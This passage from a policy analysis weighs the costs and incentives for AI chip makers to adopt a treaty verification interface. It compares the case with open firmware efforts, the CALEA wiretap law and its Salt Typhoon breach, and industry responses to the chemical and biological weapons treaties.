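Old firmware may be too untidy to publish or too closely tied to secret parts of the chip, so a company may have to rewrite it. Caliptra's founders avoided the problems of old firmware by writing a small block from scratch. AMD did something similar in 2023, when it announced openSIL, an open replacement for the closed code that starts its processors, and planned to have it ready for products in 2026. The top of Petrie and Aarne's estimate for a security block is 40 person-years, which would cost $16 million. Rewriting most of a GPU's firmware might take 200 person-years, or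 $80 million at the same rate.

A company can also publish the code for one layer and move its secrets to another. When Nvidia published the source code of its Linux driver in 2022, much of the driver's work had already moved into closed firmware on the GPU. Negotiators would therefore have to specify which functions the published code must perform.

A chip maker may not have the right to publish all the code in its products, because some of it may be licensed from third parties. Caliptra's founders used an open processor design called VeeR, which they could publish along with their own work. A maker with licensed code would have to replace it, buy wider rights, or limit access to reviewers who had signed confidentiality agreements. The cost depends on private contracts, so any figure would be a guess.

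Publishing a chip's code can expose its flaws to attackers, and a maker cannot fix a flaw in permanent start-up code on chips it has already sold. But secrecy has not protected closed security chips very well. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a closed software library from Infineon had been producing weak keys for about five years in products that had passed official security certification, including TPMs. A private review before publication would let the maker fix the worst flaws first.

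A review by three people working for 50 days would cost $375,000 in fees. Twenty such reviews a year would cost $7.5 million, although later reviews should be cheaper if they cover only the changes. The Open Compute Project also charges fees for its scheme.

Nvidia's revenue averaged about $8.9 billion a week in its latest quarter. If reviews delayed a tenth of its shipments by two weeks, about $1.8 billion of revenue would arrive late. Most of the affected customers would presumably wait. If one in ten bought from AMD instead, Nvidia would lose about $180 million in sales, far more than it would pay the reviewers.

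The fees and the smaller rewriting job come to $23.5 million in the first year, or about $4 a chip if Nvidia sells 6 million. A start-up with one product would pay $1.5 million a year in review fees alone, spread over far fewer chips, so a treaty body might need to subsidise small makers.

Delay is the drawback that Nvidia should care about most, and it is also the easiest to control. Reviewers could work to a fixed deadline, and makers could release urgent security fixes immediately and have them reviewed afterwards. If every maker faced the same wait, Nvidia's customers could not avoid it by switching to AMD.

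### Why cloud companies could get what they wanted

A few large cloud companies buy a great deal of hardware, and Nvidia told investors in 2025 that they provided about half of its data-centre revenue. After talking to engineers in 2022, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require Caliptra in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought. The contracts are not public, but suppliers would have had good reason to take the possibility seriously. Microsoft and Google were also designing their own chips.

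They also asked for something easy to give, because the block is small and free to license, and it reveals little about the rest of the chip. Customers choose a GPU for its speed and software, not its root of trust, so Nvidia could share this part with AMD without making it easier for anyone to leave CUDA. In the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, Nvidia gave standardised security as one of its reasons for taking part.

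The cloud companies also benefited. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presents Caliptra as a way to prove that the hardware protects customers' confidential work. A bank that can check this is more likely to put its data in Microsoft's cloud.

Caliptra gives cloud companies such as Microsoft evidence about their suppliers' chips, whereas a neutral interface for verifying a treaty would give governments evidence about what those companies did with the chips. Microsoft could easily support Caliptra and still lobby against the treaty interface. Its attitude might change once governments decided to require verification anyway, because it would then want one interface for its whole data centre instead of a different one for each maker's chips.

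### Whether governments buy enough AI chips

The US government is a much smaller customer for AI chips than it was for office computers. The Government Accountability Office puts federal spending on information technology at more than $100 billion a year, mostly for running existing systems. Even if $10 billion of that went to Nvidia, it would be only about 2.3% of the company's annual data-centre revenue at its latest rate. Solstice, a supercomputer planned for the Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory, is to have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, or 1.25% to 2.5% of the 4 to 8 million that Nvidia might sell in a year.

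A share of that size would not normally lead Nvidia to redesign its main products, but it might justify a small change, since putting the same security block into every chip would probably be cheaper than making a special version for the government. The Defense Department's experience with the TPM suggests that such a rule works best when the technology is cheap and makers have already started to adopt it.

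The government has more influence through the cloud. It buys computing services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it could require verified chips for any AI system that federal agencies use. These companies would then pass the requirement on to Nvidia and AMD. But the cloud companies might put the verified chips in separate data centres for government customers, as they already do for secret work, and leave the rest of their business unchanged. To prevent this, the rule would need to cover every data centre of any company that wanted federal contracts. Large cloud companies earn most of their money elsewhere, so some might give up the contracts.

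Beijing already requires state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips* reports that approvals by the country's official security assessors in effect serve as a purchasing list for government agencies and central state-owned companies. If the assessors added a verification interface to their requirements, Huawei and its Chinese competitors would have a strong reason to build one. But they would build the version Beijing specified, which might be closer to Huawei's controlling design than to a TPM.

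Purchasing rules could therefore get compatible hardware into many chips in both countries, especially if the two governments published the same specification. But the rules would not make private companies turn the interface on, and an AI developer that owned its data centres and had no government customers could leave it off. Inspectors might want to check that developer most.

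## The US wiretap law that required a standard interface

Unlike purchasing rules, a law can bind a company that has no government customers. The U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA, required every American telephone company to build in a way for the authorities to obtain calls and call records, and required equipment makers to help. A treaty could similarly divide the work between data-centre operators and chip makers.

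### Separate duties for carriers and manufacturers

The main duty fell on carriers, the companies that run telephone networks. When a court order or other lawful authorisation required it, a carrier had to be able to:

1. intercept one customer's communications without picking up anyone else's;
2. supply call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled;
3. deliver both in a format that the government could send to a place away from the carrier's premises;
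4. do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other customers' privacy and the secrecy of the wiretap.

A carrier did not have to decrypt a message unless it had provided the encryption and held the information needed to undo it.

Manufacturers had a duty to the carriers to supply the necessary features "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge". They could therefore earn money from the requirement, and the carriers, who were liable if the equipment fell short, had a reason to press them to deliver. Under a similar law for AI chips, Nvidia would answer to the cloud company, which would answer to the inspectors.

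The arrangement also left carriers dependent on their suppliers. In *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, one carrier said new interception software generally took 18 to 24 months to develop. Other carriers complained that manufacturers had delivered flawed software, which the carriers then had to fix at significant expense.

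### What Congress offered in return

Congress let the industry write the technical standard. A carrier or manufacturer that followed a published industry standard counted as complying with the law. A safe harbour in export law could similarly protect a chip maker that ran an approved check. CALEA also barred law enforcement agencies from requiring or forbidding any particular design. If an agency thought the industry's standard was deficient, it could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to set a better one.

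Congress authorised $500 million to compensate carriers for modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995. If the government did not pay to modify an old switch (the machine that connects calls), the switch counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay to make newer equipment compliant, but they could ask the FCC to rule that compliance was not reasonably achievable. If the FCC agreed, the government had to pay the extra cost or go without the modification.

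The penalties were mild. A court could order a carrier to comply only if the authorities had no reasonable alternative and the technology was available. The maximum fine for ignoring the order was $10,000 a day, less than 1% of the daily fine the European Commission later imposed on Microsoft for incomplete documentation.

### The dispute over scope

The requirements were due to take effect in October 1998, four years after the law passed. By April 1996 the FBI, which managed the programme, had not finalised its requirements or paid any carrier, according to *Status of CALEA Implementation* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Two years later, carriers had not modified any equipment under the law.

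| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1996 | The FBI publishes the capabilities it wants |
| December 1997 | An industry group publishes its interim standard, J-STD-025 |
| March 1998 | The Justice Department asks the FCC to add nine missing capabilities |
| August 1999 | The FCC requires six of the nine, and the industry appeals |
| August 2000 | A federal appeals court sends four of them back to the FCC |
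| April 2002 | The FCC again requires all six, by 30 June |

One of the six was the ability to show who had joined or left a conference call. The argument over such details lasted more than four years after the industry published its standard. The auditors called the slow development of standards the main reason for the delay on landline networks.

The FBI had little power in the standards groups. It had one vote in each, and officials told auditors that industry members could easily overrule it, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008). In February 2003, the FBI stopped actively participating in work on a wireless data standard after the group had rejected its proposals several times.

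Carriers also invoked the ban on dictating designs. SBC, a large telephone company, expected the FBI to say that there was no technical reason to refuse interception software from Siemens. SBC answered in advance that its own engineers were better judges of that, and that requiring the software would amount to dictating its network's architecture.

Meanwhile, the deadline moved to 2000, then 2002, 2004 and 2006. The FBI supported many of these extensions because carriers that asked for them had to share their installation schedules and give priority to the places where police most needed wiretaps. About 1,400 carriers applied for extensions in 2000 and about 400 in 2004.

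### Where the money went, and how many switches complied

The government put $499.6 million into the compensation fund. It spent $451.7 million on software licences from manufacturers, including Nortel, Lucent, Motorola and Siemens, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported in 2008. Carriers could install the software free of charge. Only $7.5 million went to carriers for installing, activating and testing it, and Congress took back $40.3 million in 2007.

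The purchase secured the manufacturers' cooperation but did not get the software switched on. Two carriers eventually agreed to activate it on old switches for about $2,500 each. Another asked for $170 million, which the FBI considered completely unjustified. The auditors asked five landline carriers about their equipment in 2005, and four could give figures for switches installed before 1995:

| Carrier | Old switches | Compliant |
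|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900 | 0 |
| B | 634 | 634 |
| D | 1,311 | 989 |
| E | 290 | 1 |
| Total | 4,135 | 1,624 (39%) |

All five said their newer switches all complied. Those with unmodified old switches said they were waiting for the FBI's money. An old switch counted as compliant until the government paid, so they lost nothing by waiting.

It is unclear when, or whether, the whole telephone network complied. In 2006 the FBI estimated that 10 to 20% of landline switches had the software activated, compared with about 90% of newer mobile switches. But in the FBI's voluntary survey of December 2005, carriers reported that nearly 40% of 3,858 switches could not produce a compliant wiretap, which implies that about 60% could. The auditors could not confirm the FBI's estimate. Nobody had a complete list of carriers, and the law did not require carriers to report their progress. By then the FBI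 had not sought any enforcement orders.

### How Salt Typhoon reached the wiretap systems

In September 2024 the press reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state, a group US officials call Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telecoms companies. The White House had confirmed nine victims by the end of that year, according to Fortune (2024).

On 13 November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the intruders had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the intruders had also copied some of the information that American law enforcement agencies had requested under court orders.

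A senior FBI official said that December, in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), that the hackers had accessed the systems carriers maintain under CALEA but had not necessarily entered through them in every case. At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system. The FCC's draft order *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) attributes the attacks to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

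CALEA's narrow security rule bars anyone from activating an interception at a carrier's switching premises without lawful authorisation and the direct involvement of one of the carrier's employees. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that this provision also required carriers to secure their whole networks, for instance by changing default passwords. Under new leadership, the FCC (2025) rescinded the ruling that November as a misreading of the law. The carriers' trade associations welcomed the decision in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026) found that the FCC should have submitted the rescission to Congress before it took effect, so the rescission's legal status is uncertain.

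The agency that receives wiretap data is a target too. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports a breach of the networks that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps. An international inspectorate that collected reports from thousands of data centres would also be a target.

### How far this supports the chip makers' warning

Nvidia argues that any access built in for a government will also attract attackers. The Salt Typhoon hack supports this argument, because foreign spies got into a publicly known system where carriers had gathered sensitive information. A spy who knows whom the FBI is monitoring can warn those people, which may do more damage than reading their messages.

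But the official statements do not show that the access system caused the break-ins. At the two companies the FBI official described, the hackers were already inside and could probably have stolen ordinary call records even without CALEA. The networks also had older problems. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a 2022 study for CISA that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in them. The case is therefore good evidence that mandated access can make a break-in more harmful, but weak evidence that it makes one more likely.

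How much of this applies to AI chips depends on what the interface can read.

| | CALEA interception system | Read-only verification interface |
|---|---|---|
| Information delivered | Calls, messages and call records of chosen people | Chip identity, firmware version and evidence of the chip's work |
| When it runs | When a carrier's employee activates it | Regularly or all the time |
| Who may know | Not the person under surveillance | The operator and its customers |
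| Who receives the data | The country's own authorities | Inspectors, perhaps from a rival state |
| What a thief could gain | Private conversations and the names of suspects | A data centre's capacity and activity, or an AI model if the interface can copy memory |

An important difference is that a wiretap has to be unobtrusive, and a hidden system is presumably easier to misuse unnoticed. Operators would know about a verification interface, so they could record every reading and compare the record with the inspectors' requests. An unexplained reading would be a sign of an intruder.

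The verification interface would run far more often than a wiretap, so it is more exposed in one respect: an attacker would not have to trigger it. This matters a great deal if the output is a snapshot of memory that contains a model, but little if it is a signed total of operations. For snapshots, the chip makers' warning is about as strong as it is for wiretaps.

Negotiators could let routine totals leave the site automatically through a one-way connection. For snapshots, they could borrow CALEA's rule and require an employee of the operator to approve each one, with any refusal reported to the treaty body. They should not borrow CALEA's requirement to deliver data to another location. Inspectors could instead examine snapshots inside the data centre and take away only their conclusions.

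### Which terms could work across borders

Paying for the engineering probably did the most to win over the manufacturers, and doing the same for chips would be affordable. If rewriting a GPU maker's firmware cost $80 million, as in the earlier illustration, the $451.7 million that the FBI spent on licences would cover five makers. The same sum would cover little of the cost of adding new hardware to every chip, since it comes to only about $75 for each of the 6 million chips that Nvidia might sell in a year.

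CALEA's fund paid foreign manufacturers as well as American ones, including Nortel, which was Canadian, and Siemens, which is German. Both were from allied countries and sold to American carriers. Congress would be very unlikely to pay Huawei, so each government would have to fund its own makers. Each government should also ask those makers for their accounts, because the FBI's auditors lacked the cost information they needed to tell whether the FBI had paid a reasonable price for the licences.

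The exemption for old equipment would do less harm with AI chips than it did with telephone switches, because operators keep switches for decades, while frontier AI chips fall out of use in about three or four years. The exemption would still need a fixed end date. Otherwise, a developer could keep a large stock of old chips outside the agreement.

Legal protection for companies that follow the standard is worth copying, provided every party to the treaty recognises it. Nvidia would gain little from a certificate that the United States accepted but China could ignore. If both countries accepted it, the company could build one design for all its markets and know in advance that inspectors would approve it.

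Companies could write the first draft of that standard, since they know their chips best, but CALEA's history suggests that they should not control the timetable. The treaty body could prepare a simpler standard in advance, to take effect on a fixed date if the companies had not produced an acceptable one. The companies would then have a reason to finish on time, because they would otherwise have to follow a standard they had not written.

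The treaty could keep a weaker form of the ban on dictating designs. It would have to specify the content and format of the reports, as well as the tests that a chip must pass, but it could leave the internal circuits to each maker. Stronger protection against tampering might still require some common hardware.

Chip makers would also want limits on how far the rules could grow. In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband and internet telephone companies by reinterpreting the existing text, and a court upheld the decision the next year. Police needed access to these new services because people were moving to them. By 2006, almost 90% of wiretaps were on mobile phones, yet the FBI still planned to spend its remaining money on landlines. A treaty could let its administrators add new types of chip as technology changed, but require all the parties to agree before the interface collected any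 new type of data.

Disputes would be harder to settle than they were under CALEA. The FCC and the American courts could rule definitively on the six capabilities, though slowly, but no court has authority over both Nvidia and Huawei. The treaty would need its own panel, with deadlines for its decisions. Compliance should be easier to measure, because the chips would send signed reports. An inspector with a list of registered chips could see which ones had not sent one, whereas the FBI had to ask carriers whether their switches worked.

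## Industry support and opposition in two weapons treaties

An AI treaty would involve foreign inspectors, unlike CALEA, which applied only in the United States and served US police. American companies have faced the prospect of foreign inspections twice. In the 1990s chemical makers campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons and opens civilian plants to inspection, and the US Senate approved it in 1997. Drug companies resisted a similar inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 ban on germ weapons, and the US government rejected that system in 2001.

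### How chemical makers helped to write the rules

President Reagan proposed the chemical treaty to the United Nations in 1984, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), which represented almost 200 companies, worked with American negotiators for most of that time. Its president, Fred Webber, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the industry had helped draft the rules for inspections and record-keeping, then tested them repeatedly in practice (*Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997).

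The companies had been less confident in 1989, when Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who led much of the industry's work on the treaty, said that many chemical makers had "already accepted the reality that a good treaty means significant losses of information". Webber told the senators that the industry no longer held this view, because negotiators had since improved the text.

The rules are strictest for the chemicals closest to weapons. Joe Biden, then a senator and a supporter of the treaty, gave these estimates at the hearing:

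| Chemicals | Annual amount that brings a site under the rules | US sites |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and direct precursors with little commercial use | Almost any | 11 |
| Schedule 2: direct precursors with limited commercial use | 1 ton for most | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3: indirect precursors with wide commercial use | 30 tons | About 100 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tons, or 30 tons for some types | Up to 1,800 |

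Most of these sites only had to file a three-page form giving their location and a broad range for their output, without naming any chemical. The rules exempted breweries, oil refineries and plastics makers. By Webber's count, about 200 facilities had to both report and accept inspections, and most belonged to his members. The Commerce Department expected about 40 routine inspections of commercial plants a year.

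### How managed access protects trade secrets

Before a routine inspection, the US government and the treaty's inspectorate negotiate a facility agreement, which sets the rules for inspecting that site. The company first tells the Commerce Department what it wants to keep secret, and it can attend the negotiations. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company, feared that visitors could copy a process by seeing how his firm had arranged its equipment or what temperature it used. William Reinsch, a Commerce official, answered that the agreement could keep those details hidden. Dixie would only have to show that it was not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

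A challenge inspection follows an accusation by another member state and can take place at any site, declared or not. The rules for these inspections provide for *managed access*. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000) explain in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* that inspectors first negotiate with the host country over what they may do and where they may go. The host can take the measures it thinks necessary to protect confidential information, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way.

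An AI treaty could use the same method. If Nvidia refused to let inspectors read a firmware routine it considered secret, it would have to offer other evidence that the routine could not falsify a count of training operations, such as a test on chips the inspectors had picked.

Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that managed access has a weakness, because inspectors kept out of a room can still learn what happens inside it. In a mock inspection of a rocket-propellant plant, analysts worked out the ingredients and much of the production process from samples taken outside the building. Reinsch replied that the Defense Department had developed procedures to limit what the instruments showed. A power sensor used in AI inspections might raise a similar problem if it recorded more about a customer's work than the treaty required.

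The Senate dealt with part of Bailey's concern by insisting that no sample from an American site go abroad for analysis. A 1998 law also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. These exceptions protect American companies, but other countries can demand the same ones, which weakens the treaty for everyone.

### Trade limits and the 1997 vote

The CWC restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Since April 2000, members have been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. They also need assurances about how a non-member will use Schedule 3 chemicals. Under Reagan and Bush, the United States had insisted on trade penalties to pressure reluctant countries. But by early 1997 enough states had ratified the treaty for it to take effect on 29 April, with or without the United States. The White House's *Industry strongly supports CWC*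 warned that if the United States stayed out, restrictions meant for rogue states would fall on American companies.

The industry's estimate of the damage changed several times. In 1996 the CMA estimated that about $600 million a year of exports was at risk. According to Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, the CMA said in March 1997 that lost sales would be at most $227 million. In April, Webber corrected the original claim, saying that $500 million to $600 million was the value of exports and imports combined. Helms objected that a single pesticide, amiton, made up more than half of the new figure and went largely to countries that had not ratified the treaty either. Webber did not have the numbers to answer him. A speech on 23 April, eight days after Webber's correction, still gave the annual loss of exports as $600 million (Congressional Record, 1997).

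Even the original figure was only 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports. But few plants would be inspected. Divided among the 200 facilities, $500 million comes to $2.5 million of trade each, probably more than the cost of an inspection every five years or so. The companies also worried about customers for their other products. In 1996, the heads of 53 chemical companies had warned that staying out of the treaty might jeopardise the industry's position as "the world's preferred supplier".

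Opponents argued that the CMA spoke for big business. Helms said the treaty would affect at least 3,000 companies, while the association had only 191 members. The National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business group, denied that it opposed the treaty. Its vice president, Dan Danner, said in *Business backs the CWC* that he no longer expected the treaty to affect members. The CMA's board wrote to Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott in support of the treaty. One signatory headed Sterling Chemicals, which had also sent a letter of concern that Bailey read at the hearing.

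The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). That was seven more than the required two-thirds. The industry's support probably helped by making it hard to argue that the treaty would ruin the businesses it covered, but it is unclear how many votes the support changed. Senator Chuck Hagel said at the hearing that he would decide on national security grounds, which mattered much more to him than commerce.

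The Senate also attached a condition to the chemical weapons treaty to protect biotechnology. It required President Clinton to certify that the treaty was not significantly harming legitimate business (Clinton, 1997, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting a Certification Required by the Ratification Resolution*). Drug companies therefore already had some protection under the chemical treaty when they turned to the biological one.

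### What drug makers objected to

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) came into force in 1975 without any inspections. After revelations about Soviet and Iraqi germ weapons, its members began talks in January 1995 on a protocol, an additional agreement to promote compliance. By 2000 the draft had three main parts. Countries would declare their most relevant facilities every year, inspectors would visit some of them routinely, and a country could demand an investigation of a suspected violation.

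The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's main trade association, accepted declarations, and it accepted investigations under strict conditions. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, reports that PhRMA wanted three-quarters of the treaty's governing council to approve each investigation, so that inspectors would need strong grounds for suspicion. PhRMA opposed routine visits because it thought they would put trade secrets and the reputations of innocent plants at risk. It also feared expensive new regulation.

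The companies doubted that such visits would catch anyone. Industry officials argued that a violator with enough notice could flush its equipment with bleach before the inspectors arrived, according to Seachrist in the trade publication BioWorld.

A microbial strain may take a company years to develop, but it is unusually easy to steal because a thief can grow more from a few cells. According to a 1999 congressional bill, a single strain could represent much of a company's investment, and losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

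In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department coordinated the visit badly, which made drug companies more suspicious of international inspections.

### The case that the secrets were safe

Other countries reported 12 trials of the proposed visits during the negotiations, according to Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction*, and half of these involved more than one country or foreign observers. Every trial found that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that companies could protect their secrets. The 1999 bill had called for American trials at industrial sites, but the United States reported none to the negotiators. The trials are useful evidence, but most came from US allies that already favoured a strong protocol, and a visit to a cooperative host is an easier test than a visit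 by a hostile inspector.

Rosenberg, who led a scientists' working group on biological weapons, also points out that the draft was less intrusive than the chemical treaty. It did not allow inspectors to take samples during ordinary visits, it let the host country control access, and it exempted most drug plants from declarations. Many of those plants already fell under the chemical treaty and received inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration and from countries that imported their medicines. Dando writes that the negotiators were instructed from the start to protect "sensitive commercial proprietary information".

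In August 2000 representatives of the drug industry and the Federation of American Scientists agreed on several safeguards, although they still disagreed about routine visits. The most important safeguard let site managers, rather than government officials, make managed-access decisions. Klotz and colleagues also proposed that companies approve declarations about their own sites, comment on the choice of inspectors and be protected by confidentiality agreements. They expected these terms to win more industry support. Their paper appeared more than five years into the talks and less than a year before the talks collapsed.

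### Why the US government refused

The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced the refusal in Geneva on 25 July 2001. He mentioned trade secrets in his speech, published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), but mainly argued that the protocol would not work. The raw materials for chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so only a limited number of recognisable plants make them. Inspectors can visit all of these plants in turn, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. Mahley said that for biology, the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites, and that they changed often.

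A rough comparison supports his argument. Forty inspections a year at 200 chemical plants give each plant a one-in-five chance of a visit. Sweden had proposed 50 random visits a year to biological sites worldwide, ten for each region. If all ten of the Western group's visits went to the United States and inspectors chose from 10,000 relevant sites, each site would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a visit.

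Mahley also wanted to protect American research on defences against germ weapons, including secret Defense Department and CIA projects that visits or declarations might have exposed. Another problem was that some countries wanted the protocol to abolish the Australia Group, through which supplier countries coordinate their export controls. According to Dando and Whitby (2025), Mahley added in 2010 that the United States had been concerned that many countries saw the chemical treaty as a model.

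In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), held that day, Mahley called it "incorrect" to say that drug-industry lobbying had decided the matter. He had an obvious reason to deny it, but the earlier record largely supports him. According to Tucker, the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted less intrusive inspections, while the National Security Council wanted stronger ones. The deadlock left the American delegation without a full position for three years. In September 1997 PhRMA pressed the government to adopt one, so that it could defend the industry's interests.

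The protocol might have failed even with American support. In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) says that Russia wanted to restrict investigations and that Iran, China and others wanted weaker export controls. Adoption required consensus, so any of them could have blocked it. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation and was defending his own side, but he cites these countries' own proposals. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American decision "a huge mistake". The objections Ward describes were serious, but the American refusal ended the talks before anyone could find out whether a compromise was possible.

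The industry's influence was mostly indirect. Rosenberg says that US officials encouraged companies' criticism and used it as cover for concerns they preferred not to state. The safeguards companies wanted also weakened the visits, and the government then complained that the visits would find little. She mostly blames the US government, because it had demanded many of the loopholes itself. Something similar could happen with an AI treaty if chip makers removed the most useful measurements from an interface and then argued that the interface was not worth having.

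### Which differences explain the outcomes

The chemical and drug industries faced different incentives in at least four respects:

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Trade penalty if the US stayed out | A ban on some trade with members | None comparable |
| Industry's early involvement | Years of drafting and practical tests | Less influence, and no reported US trials |
| Most sensitive thing at a site | Details of a process | A living strain that a thief could grow |
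| Effect on reputation | Staying out could link companies to weapons | A visit could cast suspicion on an innocent plant |

Trade penalties explain why the chemical makers' campaign became urgent better than they explain why it began. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) had supported a treaty for years before it estimated how much the penalties would cost the industry in lost sales. The penalties became important in 1997 because the treaty was about to take effect whether or not the Senate approved it. The protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention needed consensus, so an American refusal would block it and leave no members to impose penalties. Adding a trade ban to the protocol would therefore have made little difference to American drug companies.

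The sensitivity of a strain probably explains some of the resistance, but European companies had similar secrets. Rosenberg says that European drug and biotechnology companies, many of them parts of the same multinationals, helped their governments develop policies that favoured the protocol. This suggests that how a government works with its industry matters a good deal, although the comparison is imperfect because European governments also wanted the protocol more than Washington did.

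Early consultation therefore looks more important, especially as it changed what the chemical industry thought about secrecy. Carpenter expected serious losses in 1989, but Webber did not in 1997. The American drug industry also proved willing to help when asked for its expertise. In 2004 CSIS, a Washington think tank, brought in the drug industry's technical experts to work on strengthening controls on biological weapons (CSIS 2004). The experts heard about the chemical industry's trial inspections, but by then there was no longer a protocol to improve.

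Concern about reputation pushed the two industries in opposite directions. Chemical makers thought the public would suspect them if they stayed outside the treaty, while drug makers thought an inspection would itself raise suspicion. Regular inspections at every comparable plant should reduce the drug makers' problem, because no plant would be singled out.

Two cases with several differences between them are too few to support a firm ranking of the factors. The government's view of whether inspections would work may well have mattered more than anything the companies did. AI chips look more like chemicals than germs in how well inspections would work, since a few companies design the most advanced chips and even fewer factories can make them. A trained AI model, however, is like a microbial strain, because a thief who gets one copy has the whole product. The model usually belongs to the chip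 maker's customer, so developers may object to memory snapshots even more strongly than Nvidia does.

### What proposed AI agreements ask of chip makers

Proposals for AI agreements treat chip production mainly as something for governments to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries count their chips through declarations and inspections, or by monitoring factories as chips come off the line. Inspectors would then track the chips with cameras or on-chip mechanisms. The proposal assumes strong political will and deliberately leaves aside enforcement and the sharing of benefits, so it does not address what a chip maker would receive for cooperating.

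Aarne and Petrie go further into the factory. For the security processors in their design, they suggest that:

- manufacturing equipment might work only on the approved circuit design, unless an international representative authorised a change;
- each major bloc could keep a representative on site, alongside security cameras and background checks on staff;
- someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor;
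- inspectors would assign finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.

Random assignment could complicate deliveries for a company whose customers want their chips on a fixed date. The representatives might also see yields, production volumes and other companies' orders, which would be a particular problem for Huawei and its suppliers. Facility agreements like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention could limit what the representatives saw. Nvidia and AMD do not own the factories that make their processors, so TSMC would bear much of this burden.

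At least one draft AI treaty includes trade terms. Members could sell AI chips to one another, with government approval presumed, but could not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Approval would not be presumed for equipment sales between members, because a country could build its own chip industry and then leave the treaty. Companies in non-member countries could still rent chips located in member countries, under monitoring, although the drafters suggest that members could ban this too.

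The chemical treaty also promised its members easier trade, but more loosely. They agreed not to keep restrictions on one another that were incompatible with the treaty and would impede peaceful trade in chemicals, and to review their national rules to match. Reinsch told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States would keep its export controls on Iran and Libya even if they joined. A presumption of approval would be worth much more to Nvidia than a promise that left such controls in place. China and Hong Kong provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the H20 ban, while the chemical makers had only about 1% of their exports at stake. Burga's conditional export controls offer a similar exchange through national law, but they exclude China.

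The draft's presumption concerns permission to export the chips, so it would still not make Beijing buy them. The ban on sales to outsiders would mostly pressure smaller countries that import chips. If the United States stayed out, the other members would be trying to isolate the country whose companies design most of the world's AI chips. They could hurt Nvidia badly only if Taiwan joined and stopped TSMC from supplying American buyers, which is very unlikely while Taiwan depends on American military support.

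## What each chip maker would gain and lose

Trade terms in a treaty would change only one part of a chip maker's calculation. The precedents suggest six parts in all, and a company that cared only about profit would accept the interface if:

*M* + *P* + *R* > *E* + *S* + *D*

Each letter stands for dollars of yearly profit, compared with what the company would earn without the interface.

| Term | What it covers | How to estimate it |
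|---|---|---|
| *M*, market access | Sales the interface opens or keeps | Extra sales × gross margin after any tariff × the chance of getting them |
| *P*, penalties avoided | Fines for diverted chips | Fall in the yearly chance of a fine × its size |
| *R*, harsher rule avoided | A stricter law that the interface makes less likely | Fall in the yearly chance of the law × the profit it would destroy |
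| *E*, engineering | Parts, design work and reviews | Cost per chip × chips sold, plus fixed costs |
| *S*, switching | Customers who can now leave more easily | Lost sales × gross margin |
| *D*, distrust | Buyers or suppliers who dislike inspection | Lost sales × gross margin |

Company accounts and market research supply most of the revenue figures. The probabilities and the lost sales are guesses, and their main use is to show which of them matter. The base case assumes that:

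- the interface is a common block inside the chip and costs $100 per chip, plus $27.5 million a year for reviews and for rewriting firmware (an $80 million job spread over four years);
- accepting it gives Nvidia and AMD a 20% chance of selling to China again at the rate of their best recent quarter under US licences;
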